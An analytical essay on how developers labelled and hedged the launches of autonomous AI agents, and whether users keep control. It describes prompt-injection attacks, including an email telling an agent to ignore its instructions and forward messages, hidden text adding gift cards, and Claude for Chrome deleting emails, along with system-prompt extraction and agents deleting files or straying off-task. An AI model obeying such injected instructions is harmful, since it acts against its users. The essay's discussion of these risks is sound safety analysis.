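# Research-preview labels and safety caveats in the launch of autonomous AI agents

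## Agents, preview labels and the promise of human control

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as clicking, typing, running commands or sending messages, whereas a chatbot answers in text and leaves any action to the user. In October 2024 the American developer Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer, and in January 2025 its competitor OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser. Both companies advertised how much these products could do on their own, and both attached hedges to them. Here, a hedge is anything a developer adds to a launch to limit people's expectations of the product or the developer's responsibility for it, such as a "research preview" or "beta" label, a step at which the user must approve an action, a warning or a contract term.

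The hedges matter because the same two companies also promised that people would stay in control. That promise does not in itself contradict selling the agents as independent, since a taxi passenger does not steer but can tell the driver to stop. But a passenger asleep in the back has control only in theory, and how close an agent's user comes to that position depends on details of the agent's design.

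Researchers define "agent" in slightly different ways. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) bases its definition on acting in the world. An image classifier has little agency because it only produces an output, while a language model that can book a holiday or send an email for its user has a good deal. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, instead treats agency as a matter of degree, based on how hard the system's goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it copes with surprises, and how far it can work without human supervision. By that last criterion, a product becomes more of an agent as it relies less on human supervision, so a developer who advertises a better agent is partly advertising less supervision.

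### Ordering groceries, with and without an agent

Shavit and colleagues illustrate agents with a request for help baking a good chocolate cake tonight. A chatbot responds with a recipe and a shopping list. The user then opens a shop's website, chooses the brands, logs in, checks the total and pays. Because the user carries out these steps, they control the purchase without a specially designed safeguard against, for example, buying the wrong flour.

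An agent does the work for the user in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the agent has finished or needs to ask something. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), which has groceries among its first examples, explains that the agent sees a web page through screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. To buy flour, it captures the shop's home page, clicks on the search box, types "flour", captures the results, and continues in this way to the checkout. Shavit and colleagues warn that small failures add up over such a chain. If slips are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a forty-step order without a slip only about 67% of the time.

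Operator launched with two hedges that applied before the user typed anything, a "research preview" label and restricted access. "Research preview" is a developer's name for an early release that it presents as limited, unfinished and meant for learning from use. The term has no fixed legal meaning, but OpenAI explained it as meaning that Operator "has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback". At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan in the United States could use the product. A system card is a developer's published report on the risks, tests and safeguards of a model or product. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company limited access so that it could watch real use closely and strengthen the safeguards before a wider release. Limiting access may well reduce the number of people who come to harm, but it does not prevent mistakes in any one user's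 order.

Then comes the instruction, and with it the refused tasks, which are requests the agent should turn down whatever the user wants. OpenAI named banking transactions and high-stakes choices such as a decision on a job application. A cake recipe can run into this hedge too. The software developer Simon Willison published what he reported to be Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, after Johann Rehberger had extracted a copy. According to Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the text told the agent to refuse tasks related to alcohol, so a user who wants rum in the cake has to buy it in person. (Song lyrics were on the same list.)

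OpenAI's Operator agent should ask the user to take over when a website requires a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle used to keep out bots. In takeover mode, the user operates the agent's browser directly, and OpenAI said that Operator does not collect or screenshot what the user enters. Users who are watching the agent can also take over at any time without being asked.

Operator's instructions, which Willison published, were not to ask for confirmation before adding items to a cart or taking other intermediate steps. This is sensible, since repeated questions would be tedious, but it means that the user reviews brands, quantities and prices all at once, at the end.

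That review is the confirmation prompt, a pause for the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI wanted one before any action that changes the state of the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The prompt is a trained behaviour rather than a fixed block, so it depends on the model correctly identifying which actions need approval. It also depends on the user checking the details. When OpenAI tested the model on everyday tasks without safeguards, one of the errors was a wrong item in a food delivery order. A confirmation prompt catches that error only if the user compares the cart with the recipe before approving the order, rather than just glancing at the total.

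In watch mode, Operator pauses on email and financial sites when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and resumes when the user returns. Because the user's absence triggers the pause, the safeguard does not depend on the model judging an action risky. It is also the only hedge that withdraws part of what Operator offers, because users cannot hand over a task on those sites and go do something else. Watch mode can detect whether the user is present, but not whether they are paying attention.

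Finally, OpenAI warned in writing that "no system is flawless and this is still a research preview", and that Operator may make mistakes. Such a disclaimer can make a careful user more careful, but it doesn't change how the agent behaves.

Most of these safeguards depend on someone being at the computer, but early users saw the appeal of leaving the agent to work alone. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who tried Anthropic's agent before its release, asked it for a high school lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*. Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived* quotes his account of how he "delegated a complex task and walked away from [his] computer". He returned to finished drafts and found no obvious errors in them. When he had the same agent play a computer game, one mistake led to many more until he stepped in, and he concluded that he would not feel comfortable delegating to it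 routinely.

### Prompt injection

A user may need to stop an agent because it has made a mistake or because someone else has taken control of it. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that lead an agent to act against its user's wishes. It works because a language model takes in the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the contents of the web page together, and has no dependable way to tell which of them carry authority. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email with instructions to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. In the grocery order, the recipe page might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to add gift cards to the cart. An agent that followed it could spend the user's money, whereas a chatbot would only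 write something foolish.

Developers defend against prompt injection partly by training and partly with a second model that monitors the screen and can pause the task. They also rely on the user. In a later system card for Operator, OpenAI listed confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "base layers of defense" against prompt injection. Users are therefore expected to catch attacks as well as mistakes such as the wrong brand of flour, and an attack, unlike a mistake, may be deliberately made to look like an ordinary request. Anthropic gave its customers some of this responsibility from the start. Its *Developing a computer use model*, which accompanied the October 2024 release, described the danger and advised users of the public beta to take "the relevant precautions".

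### Where the "research preview" label came from

Software companies have long used "beta" for a version that outsiders may try before the maker considers it finished. "Research preview" has the same meaning but also suggests scientific study. The name fitted when OpenAI first used it in the spring of 2022 for DALL·E 2, a system that generates images from written descriptions. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) lists 200 artists, researchers and trusted users as the first audience. By May the company was admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) gave the purpose as learning about the technology's capabilities and limitations. In July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced the next stage, in which the company invited a million people and began charging for extra use.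 OpenAI removed the waiting list in September.

Unlike earlier research previews, ChatGPT was open to anyone when it came out on 30 November 2022. The Decoder announced this in its headline, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI (2022) still called the release a research preview, offered it free for as long as the preview lasted, and said its purpose was to get users' feedback. About eight months earlier, the label had applied to a release limited to 200 people. It no longer implied restricted access, only a warning about quality and a request for comments.

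That was arguably enough for a chatbot. OpenAI admitted in the same post that its models usually guessed what the user meant when they should have asked. After a wrong guess in a conversation, the user has to send another message, but an agent that guesses wrong can buy something the user didn't want.

Developers followed no common rule in labelling the first agents. Operator was a research preview with restricted access, while Anthropic called its computer-operating Claude a "public beta" and opened it to developers who built on its software. Readers can infer from either label that the developer considers the product unfinished, but not who may use it, what the agent may do or how long the arrangement will last.

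### What the developers had promised

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee and urged senators to think of the model GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and one that people have "a great deal of control over", according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He told reporters the same day that he wanted to discourage people from treating AI as a living thing, as shown in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*.

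Altman was answering a question about jobs, and most people knew GPT-4 as a chatbot, so it would be unfair to read his remark about control as a pledge about agents. But agents did come up at the hearing. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who testified beside him, told the senators about Auto-GPT, a program that outside developers had built to give such models direct access to the internet and the ability to write source code. Altman also said he worried that as models get better, users may apply less and less of their own judgement to the output, a concern in some tension with his remark about control.

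The white paper by Shavit and colleagues, published seven months later, is more specific but also more hesitant. They recommend that users authorise the most important actions, such as large and irreversible payments. They add that users need enough context to understand each request, and that users who must approve many requests will approve each one quickly. They worry that review will become a "rubber stamp", and they leave open whether a minimum review time would help.

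Another of their practices is legibility, meaning that the user can see what the agent has done and why. A log of actions slows the agent down less than approvals do, so it can cover more actions, but it comes after the fact, so they advise using it only for reversible actions. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its decision, and may be too long for a person to follow.

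The white paper is firmest on interruption. A user should always be able to shut the agent down, the agent should not be able to tamper with the attempt, and the shutdown should also stop any other agents it has started. Stopping an agent partway through a task can still cause problems. If a user halts an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people after it has invited two, those two will turn up for a meeting that was never fully arranged. The white paper suggests that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as an automatic notice to the people already invited.

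The white paper does not commit OpenAI to any of this. It offers building blocks for standards that did not yet exist, and it says that its practices do not cover attackers hijacking agents, although it predicts that this will be a significant problem. By the time OpenAI launched Operator, it had dropped this caution and said it had trained the agent so that its user "is always in control".

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, published in August 2025, describes a tension between the independence that makes agents valuable and the control people should keep over how agents pursue their goals, "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made". It gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which by default could read files without asking but had to ask before changing anything. Users could stop it at any time, but they could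 also give up some of this control by granting lasting permission for routine tasks. The framework's opening paragraph describes an agent as a collaborator that handles a whole project "while you focus on other priorities". A person who uses an agent this way is poorly placed to exercise the control that the framework promises.

### Four tests

None of these documents defines control precisely enough to determine whether a given set of labels and caveats provides it. Four conditions, drawn mostly from the developers' own writing, seem a fair standard.

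A person must be able to stop each consequential action. "Consequential" can mean what it meant in OpenAI's policy on confirmations, an action that changes something in the world, so the test does not require confirmation before every click. It also allows a person to approve several actions together. Anthropic later added a mode to Claude Code in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan before anything happens. That could pass if the agent keeps to the plan and the user can still intervene along the way. An agent that sometimes fails to ask for a required confirmation does not pass, and neither does one whose stop button works only after an order has gone through.

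People must also usually notice when they ought to use that ability. This condition is harder for a developer to meet, because no developer controls the user's attention. Altman raised the problem in 2023 as a worry, and Shavit and colleagues raised it as an open question. By April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its own customers sometimes tuned out repeated prompts. "Usually" is deliberately loose, because failing to notice a problem with a bag of flour matters less than failing to notice one with a bank transfer, and a fair reading of the evidence has to take that into account.

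The third condition is that people can still stop the agent after the preview ends. A developer that labels a product a preview is asking for patience because the product is unfinished, which implies that the finished one will be safer. OpenAI said it would release Operator more widely once it was confident in its safety at scale. A developer may remove approval steps as a product moves to general availability, the stage at which it offers the product as finished to all eligible customers, and still meet this condition if it replaces them with something equally good that lets a person intervene. Otherwise, users had that control only during the trial period.

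Whoever bears the loss when an agent causes harm should be someone who could have prevented it. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds out, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have withheld the credit card, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer. Each can blame another, and in the worst case the loss falls on someone who had no reasonable way of avoiding it. Shavit and colleagues do not say how to divide responsibility. In a footnote about medical diagnosis, they suggest that more of it may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent, and perhaps more on the app's developer when the agent is marketed to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.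 On that view, responsibility depends partly on how the agent is advertised.

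## What the launch announcements claimed and what they warned of

Between October 2024 and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft launched agents under a preview, beta or experimental label. Each company described work that a user could hand over, and each gave reasons to be careful. Some of the warnings were mostly compatible with the advertised uses, but a user who followed others would lose most of the benefit.

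### How the companies described their agents' independence

In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic called Claude's ability to operate a computer groundbreaking, but also "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. The company also named six companies, including DoorDash and Canva, that were already trying Claude on tasks with dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. That is an ambitious use for an error-prone tool, because small errors add up over a long task.

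Anthropic also admitted to two mishaps while its staff were recording demonstrations. In one, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In the other, it left a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Nothing important was at stake in either case, but a similar misclick in somebody's email account might cause harm.

Google was just as cautious two months later with Project Mariner, an agent that worked through a Chrome browser extension. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called Mariner an early research prototype that was slow and not always accurate (Hassabis, 2024). His main claim was that it was becoming technically possible for an agent to navigate a browser.

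In January 2025, OpenAI said Operator would turn AI "from a passive tool to an active participant" while users stayed "firmly in control". It also suggested running several tasks at once, such as ordering an enamel mug on one site while booking a campsite on another. A user who does this can still stop either task, but can only watch one of them properly. Nine months later, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) used almost the same language, saying that the Copilot Actions feature would turn agents from "passive assistants into active digital collaborators".

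In March 2025, Amazon released Nova Act, a model with a software kit for building browser agents. Amazon said that agents given only a broad goal still needed "constant human hovering and supervision". To address this, it had developers split a job into small commands, such as searching or checking out, and add detailed instructions where necessary, such as to decline the insurance upsell. Amazon said that once the sequence worked, there was no need to watch each action. It demonstrated this with an agent that ordered a salad for delivery every Tuesday.

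Under Amazon's plan, supervision takes place before the agent runs. This is a reasonable way to automate a repetitive job, but websites change. If the restaurant replaces its menu or adds a pop-up, the agent will encounter the change on a Tuesday when nobody is watching. Amazon reported scores above 90% on its own tests of awkward page elements such as date pickers, but an agent with those scores could still occasionally order the wrong salad.

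### Which warnings fit the claims

An announcement can consistently claim that an agent works independently and warn that it may make mistakes, since people often delegate to fallible colleagues and check the result. Telling users to watch the agent while it works is harder to reconcile with the claim of independence, because watching takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

Google avoided the problem by promising less for Mariner. The agent could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab, so it could not work in one tab while the user read another.

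OpenAI found a different solution for Codex, a programming agent it launched in May 2025. *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, a commentary on the launch, quotes OpenAI's promise that the agent "can work on many tasks in parallel". OpenAI told users in *Introducing Codex* that they still had to "manually review and validate all agent-generated code" before integrating or running it. A programmer could therefore do something else while Codex worked, then read the code, the logs and the test results. TechSpot reported that the agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, so bad code could do little damage until a person accepted it.

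The weakness of relying on users to review changes is the amount they have to read. Someone who starts ten tasks at once gets ten sets of changes to review and has less time for each. Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, moved the check earlier by asking for approval by default before changing anything. The programmer could review smaller pieces but had to stay nearby to answer.

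OpenAI combined claim and caveat less successfully in its announcement of ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, which it launched in October 2025 and has since phased out. The browser's agent mode could act in the user's own browser, including on sites where the user was logged in. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), OpenAI admitted that its safeguards "will not stop every attack" and advised users to monitor the agent's activities. It also looked forward to people being able to "delegate the routine and stay focused on what matters most", but a user who is monitoring a routine task, such as a grocery order, is still focused on that task.

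The warnings were easy to find. According to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025), OpenAI's Pranav Vishnu told livestream viewers that sharing a browser with ChatGPT brought "an entirely new set of risks". Users also saw a notice that attackers might break the safeguards and act in their name. Meanwhile, OpenAI's team kept repeating that the user was "always in control". Maginative's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Atlas Browser With Built-In Agent Mode* observed that companies tend to say this when they introduce features that require trust.

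Atlas also had restrictions that worked even if the user wasn't watching. The agent could not download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. Users could run it in a logged-out mode, which limited its access to their accounts. These restrictions reduce the damage from a mistake or an attack that the user fails to notice, so they are more useful than the advice to monitor the agent.

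Microsoft gave conflicting advice about Copilot Actions, which could click, type and scroll through a user's programs and files. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) asked testers to "please monitor [the agents'] work closely". Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page for the same technology, described agents that complete tasks "in the background while you continue to use your device". The agent had its own account and a desktop separate from the user's, which is good for security, and the user could check progress or take over. But someone who keeps working in their own session, as the support page suggested, will not see most of what the agent does.

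Microsoft was also inconsistent about approval. On its support page, it listed having users approve all of an agent's actions as a goal, but in the October announcement it said only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" when an action is sensitive. The support page also lists a small bug: users who try to shut down Windows while the agent is active may get a warning that someone else is still using the PC.

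Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 to bring the abilities of Claude Code to people who do not program. The user gives the agent access to a folder, where it can read, edit and create files. In the announcement, *Cowork*, the company said that Claude would work with "much more agency" than in a conversation, compared the experience to leaving messages for a coworker, and promised that Claude would ask before any significant action. It also warned that Claude could delete local files on the user's instructions and might misinterpret those instructions.

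The promise and the warning are not fully consistent. If Claude always asked before a significant action, users could correct a misunderstanding about which files to delete before losing any. Anthropic's advice to give very clear guidance about deletions suggests that it did not expect these questions to prevent every mistake. It also encouraged people to try things they did not expect to work, which is good advice only when they are working on a copy of a folder.

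Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that Anthropic still argued for trusting Cowork because it shared its architecture with Claude Code, which software engineers would not trust if its work constantly needed cleaning up. But programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can quickly undo an agent's bad edit, while most people don't keep earlier versions of the files in an expenses folder.

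Claude for Chrome, an extension that let Claude click and type in the user's browser, came with unusually strong warnings. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), Anthropic said it still had vulnerabilities to fix and reported how often test attacks had succeeded. In one test, run before Anthropic added new defences, a malicious email claimed that messages needed deleting for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Thurrott's *Anthropic Brings Claude to Chrome in Early Preview* called this disclosure "a curious way to advertise a new offering". It was curious, but it would have helped readers understand the danger much better than a line saying that the product may make mistakes.

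Even so, the pilot included an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude kept only certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions. Users could answer fewer questions in this mode, although Anthropic was still finding out which questions were necessary.

Anthropic announced Claude Duet in October 2026. The agent runs on its own computer in the cloud and checks the user's connected apps every few hours. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes Anthropic's description of an agent that "keeps working even when you step away" and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. These two claims are compatible in principle, since an agent can prepare an email overnight and wait until morning for permission to send it.

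According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, the agent asks before it sends a message, pays for something, signs a document or deletes a file. Anthropic blocks some actions even when the user approves them, including trading securities and moving money between accounts. Blocking an action is a stronger safeguard than asking for approval because it also protects inattentive users. Anthropic also acknowledged that Duet could misread a conversation or misjudge how urgent something was.

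Users could not yet see Duet's browser. They had to approve a web purchase based on the agent's description of its next step, whereas a user of Operator could look at the page and take over. If Duet has misread the page, its description may well contain the same mistake. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reported that Anthropic called Duet "a partner you can trust" and would soon share more information about its safety. People could ask to join before the full safety explanation was available.

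The table sets out what each company offered at launch.

| Date | Product and developer | Label | Who got access | Claim | Caveat | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Computer use, Anthropic | Public beta | Developers who build on Claude | Operates a computer as people do, over long tasks | Error-prone; start with low-risk tasks | Filters for misuse; developers take their own precautions |
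| December 2024 | Project Mariner, Google (Hassabis) | Research prototype | Trusted testers | Completes tasks in the browser | Slow, not always accurate | Acts only in the active tab; asks before purchases |
| January 2025 | Operator, OpenAI | Research preview | Pro subscribers in the US | Makes AI an "active participant" | May make mistakes; struggles with calendars and slideshows | Takeover mode, confirmation prompts, refused tasks, watch mode |
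| March 2025 | Nova Act, Amazon | Research preview | US customers with an Amazon account | No need to watch each action once a task works | Broad goals still need constant supervision | Small commands that the developer tests first |
| May 2025 | Codex, OpenAI | Research preview | Pro, Enterprise and Team subscribers | Works on many tasks in parallel | Users must review all code | Isolated environment, logs, test results |
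| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, Anthropic | Research preview | 1,000 Max subscribers | Takes actions in the user's browser | Vulnerabilities remain; avoid sensitive sites | Permissions for each site, confirmation prompts, blocked sites |
| October 2025 | Atlas agent mode, OpenAI | Preview | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with a Mac | Lets people delegate routine work | Safeguards will not stop every attack; monitor the agent | Logged-out mode, pauses on financial sites, no downloads |
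| November 2025 | Copilot Actions, Microsoft | Experimental | Windows testers outside the European Economic Area | Works in the background | Monitor closely; new security risks | Off by default; separate account and desktop; takeover |
| January 2026 | Cowork, Anthropic | Research preview | Max subscribers with a Mac | Works with "much more agency" | May delete files after a misunderstanding | User chooses the folders; asks before significant actions |
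| October 2026 | Claude Duet, Anthropic (Engadget) | Research preview | US Pro and Max subscribers, by waitlist | Keeps working when the user steps away | May misread conversations or urgency | Approval for messages, payments, signatures and deletions; no securities trading |

### What the labels were for

Developers used labels such as "research preview" to limit how many people could be harmed, to lower expectations, and to justify learning from real use. A customer could not tell from the label which of these purposes the developer had in mind.

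Some companies did limit access to their agents, which meant they could stop admitting users if something went wrong. Google restricted Project Mariner to a small pool of hand-selected testers, according to Fast Company Middle East, which read the word "Project" as a sign of unfinished work. Anthropic opened Claude for Chrome to 1,000 people and, according to its *Claude in Chrome release notes*, expanded access to 10,000 three weeks later. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the opening of the Duet preview to 21 October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported that American subscribers could get in only through a waitlist.

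Microsoft limited Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders, volunteers who try unfinished versions of Windows, and excluded the European Economic Area. The agent could not act until an administrator of the computer turned on the underlying setting, which was off by default.

Other limits were mostly commercial, such as Operator's restriction to the Pro plan. Claude for Chrome required a Max subscription as well as a place in the pilot, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) gave the price as $100 or $200 a month. A high price limits the number of users, but it selects them for willingness to pay, which has little to do with whether they can recognise a prompt injection. People who spend that much on software may also have more valuable accounts to lose.

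Anthropic launched Cowork for Max subscribers on 12 January 2026, added Pro subscribers four days later, and added Team and Enterprise customers a week after that. By 10 February it was available on Windows and on every paid plan, still as a research preview.

For the remaining products, the label did little to limit who could use them. Any developer who used Anthropic's API could try the computer use beta. TechRadar's *Amazon launches AI agent which can take control of a web browser* reported that American customers with an Amazon account could start using Nova Act immediately. Amazon quoted its executive Rohit Prasad as saying that the website offering it would put the company's AI "into the hands of every developer and tech enthusiast". OpenAI offered the Atlas agent to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers from the first day. It restricted Codex somewhat more, initially excluding Plus subscribers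 but planning to add them soon.

A developer gives up much less by lowering expectations than by limiting access. A customer who has read "research preview" should be less surprised by a mistake, and may be less angry about it. The label can also prepare customers for changes to the product. On *Claude Managed Agents*, a sign-up page for developers, Anthropic reserved the right to make changes that could break their software during a limited research preview, with at least a week's notice. This warning helps developers decide whether to build on the product, but it doesn't help someone whose files the agent has deleted.

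Labels were also a poor guide to how mature the technology was. Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* reported that Anthropic brought computer use to Pro and Max subscribers in 2026 as a research preview, with advice not to use it for sensitive information. An earlier version had been available to developers as a public beta since 2024. A new audience may deserve a new period of caution, but customers could not tell from the label whether the audience or the technology was new.

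Learning from real use is the purpose that best fits the word "research", and the companies wanted to learn different things. Anthropic wanted to see which of Claude for Chrome's protections worked in real conditions so that it could improve its filters and permissions. Microsoft said it would add finer security and privacy controls to Windows before releasing the agent features broadly. In both cases, users could expect the preview to lead to a safer product.

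Anthropic said it was releasing Cowork early to learn what people used it for and how they thought it could be improved. It also mentioned safety, but this is mainly product research of the kind any software company does. For Duet, Anthropic planned to use testers' comments to tune when the agent messages the user. Such research is fine, but it is a weaker reason for exposing people to an agent that can delete their files.

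Most of the companies also did not say what they would have to learn before ending the preview. OpenAI said it would expand Operator once it was confident in the agent. Anthropic was a little more precise, saying it wanted to get the success rate of attacks on Claude for Chrome "much closer to zero" before a wider release. Neither statement included a number that outsiders could use to check the decision.

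### The case for gradual release

The developers' best argument is that they cannot find every problem by themselves. Anthropic explained in its Chrome announcement that internal tests do not reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit, or how malicious content appears in practice. A company can test an agent on a hundred shopping sites and still miss a problem with an unusual checkout page on another. If some faults appear only in real use, a developer has to let people use the product before it is finished.

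This supports releasing an agent to a small group first, so that the developer can find faults while they do less harm. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 10,000 tasks. In a pilot where 1,000 people each give the agent 100 tasks, it would occur about ten times, enough for the developer to notice and investigate it. If a million people did the same, it would occur about 10,000 times.

The pilot then has to grow to catch rarer faults. If a fault occurs once in a million tasks, the same 1,000 people have only about a one-in-ten chance of ever seeing it. With 10,000 people, the developer should expect to see it about once. Anthropic's step from 1,000 to 10,000 users therefore makes sense as a way to look for rarer problems, provided it had dealt with the common ones first.

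A small pilot can go well and still reveal little about the attacks that will follow a wide release, because attackers choose their targets. Few criminals will bother to design a web page to attack an agent that only 1,000 people have. OpenAI seems to have had this in mind when it warned that new attacks would emerge as agents grew in popularity. Test attacks, which developers can run without customers, are probably a better guide than a pilot without incidents.

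Anthropic had a different argument for releasing computer use in 2024. It ranks its models by AI Safety Levels, a scale on which more dangerous models require stronger safeguards, and its model at the time was at level 2. Anthropic thought it better to introduce computer use then, and deal with any safety problems "before the stakes are too high", than to add it later to a model that carried a risk of catastrophe. That argument is strong if computer use was coming anyway.

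But the argument for an early start is about catastrophic harm, and what an individual stands to lose depends much more on what the agent can access. In 2024 Anthropic advised developers to try low-risk tasks. By the time of Duet, it was offering subscribers an agent that could connect to QuickBooks, which holds a firm's accounts, and Docusign, which people use to sign contracts. The argument doesn't help much in deciding whether that preview was a good idea.

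Anthropic also argued that browser agents were inevitable and that the arrival of similar products made its work on Chrome especially urgent. The argument has some merit, since a company that stays out of the market learns less about how to protect people in it. But competition can only explain why a company released a product, not show that the release was cautious. Every company can point to the others, and each launch makes the next one seem more necessary. When Duet appeared, Engadget described Anthropic as late to the party.

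### Paying customers as testers

When Atlas came out, Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, argued that OpenAI was shifting the burden of safety onto "unsuspecting consumers" (University of Sydney, *OpenAI's Atlas browser promises ultimate convenience*, 2025). He wanted proof from OpenAI that its safeguards worked, independent security audits before such browsers became common, and clearer rules on who is liable when an agent makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it.

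"Unsuspecting" is a bit unfair to OpenAI, which had disclosed the risk in its announcement, its livestream and the product itself. But a warning is only useful if the reader can act on it. Anthropic's help page for Cowork advised users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Simon Willison (2026), the developer who had earlier published Operator's instructions, thought it unfair to ask this of people who do not program. They may not know which actions are normal and which are suspicious.

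Some of Anthropic's other advice was easier to follow. *Using Cowork safely* explained that an injection attack works only if the agent can both read material from outside the user's trusted sources and take an action that could hurt the user. Removing either ability makes the user safer. Users can do this before starting a task, for instance by keeping financial documents out of the folder, and then have less need to supervise every step.

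Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes security researchers who warned that Cowork's features made Claude increasingly likely to process sensitive data together with untrusted material that the user had not checked. This is hard to avoid because Cowork is most useful when it has both. Invoices, for example, contain confidential information and come from other people, and sorting a folder of them is the kind of chore that Anthropic was advertising.

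The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reported that, two days after the preview opened, the security firm PromptArmor documented a way to steal users' files, and that people had known about the underlying weakness since before Cowork existed. A developer can reasonably defend gradual release by saying that it needs real users to discover faults its own tests would miss, but that reason doesn't apply to a fault somebody has already found.

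Willison also partly defended Anthropic in his article. He thought the company was being honest, because nobody can guarantee that a future attack won't get through. He also pointed out that Cowork confined the agent to an isolated part of the computer by default, which was safer than his own habit of running Claude Code with its permission checks turned off. For people like him, a preview with some protection may replace a less safe setup. This is less clearly true for the customers Anthropic was trying to reach, most of whom had probably never run a programming agent.

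It is also odd for testers to pay the company, though not necessarily unfair. Many early customers are enthusiasts who want the newest product and know that it is unfinished. For the Chrome pilot, Anthropic looked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Such people are close to being real testers, while an office worker who finds Cowork in an app they already pay for is much more like an ordinary customer.

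### People who never joined the preview

Subscribers can read the "research preview" label, but an agent's mistakes can also affect people who have never heard of the preview, such as a client who receives the wrong email or a colleague whose shared file disappears. Many countries require learner drivers to display a sign that other road users can see, but a person who receives an agent's email has no reason to know about the label.

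When an administrator turns on Microsoft's experimental agent setting, it applies to every user of the device. In a family or small office, one person can therefore make the feature available on the accounts of people who never asked for it. Turning on the setting does not start an agent for every user.

Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warned that the preview left the institution without an audit trail and gave administrators only a single switch for the whole organisation. The university also noted cases in which Cowork had accidentally deleted files. If a staff member gives the agent a folder containing student records, the students bear some of the risk without being asked.

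Websites are outsiders too, although some had a chance to prepare. OpenAI worked with Instacart, DoorDash, Uber and several other companies on Operator, but the agent could also visit other companies' sites. Google began talking with the wider web industry as its testers began using Mariner. A shop that receives a mistaken order from an agent has to handle the return, whether or not it took part in those conversations.

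Confirmation prompts give outsiders some protection, since a user may notice that an email is going to the wrong person. But users mostly look after their own interests, and someone sending a hundred unwanted sales messages will approve them all. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic added systems to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. Such restrictions can protect other people even when the user would have approved the action, but they also leave the developer with fewer capabilities to advertise.

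## What changed when the preview label came off

Several agents have left preview, and their developers described the risks and controls both before and after. Comparing those descriptions helps show whether the developer removed the label because the risk had fallen, and whether it replaced any control it took away from users.

### Operator becomes ChatGPT agent

OpenAI replaced Operator on 17 July 2025, 175 days after launching it, by building its abilities into ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI did not call the new product a research preview. In a page of release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), it said Operator's separate website would remain available for only a few more weeks.

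ChatGPT agent could do much more than Operator, which worked in a browser. The new agent also had a terminal for running commands and connectors that let it read a user's email or calendar. It could repeat a finished task on a schedule, such as a report every Monday morning. It was also offered to more people. Operator had started with Pro subscribers in the United States, whereas Plus and Team subscribers were to get ChatGPT agent within days, and Enterprise and Education customers got it on 8 August. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported that people in the United Kingdom could use it immediately, while those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait.

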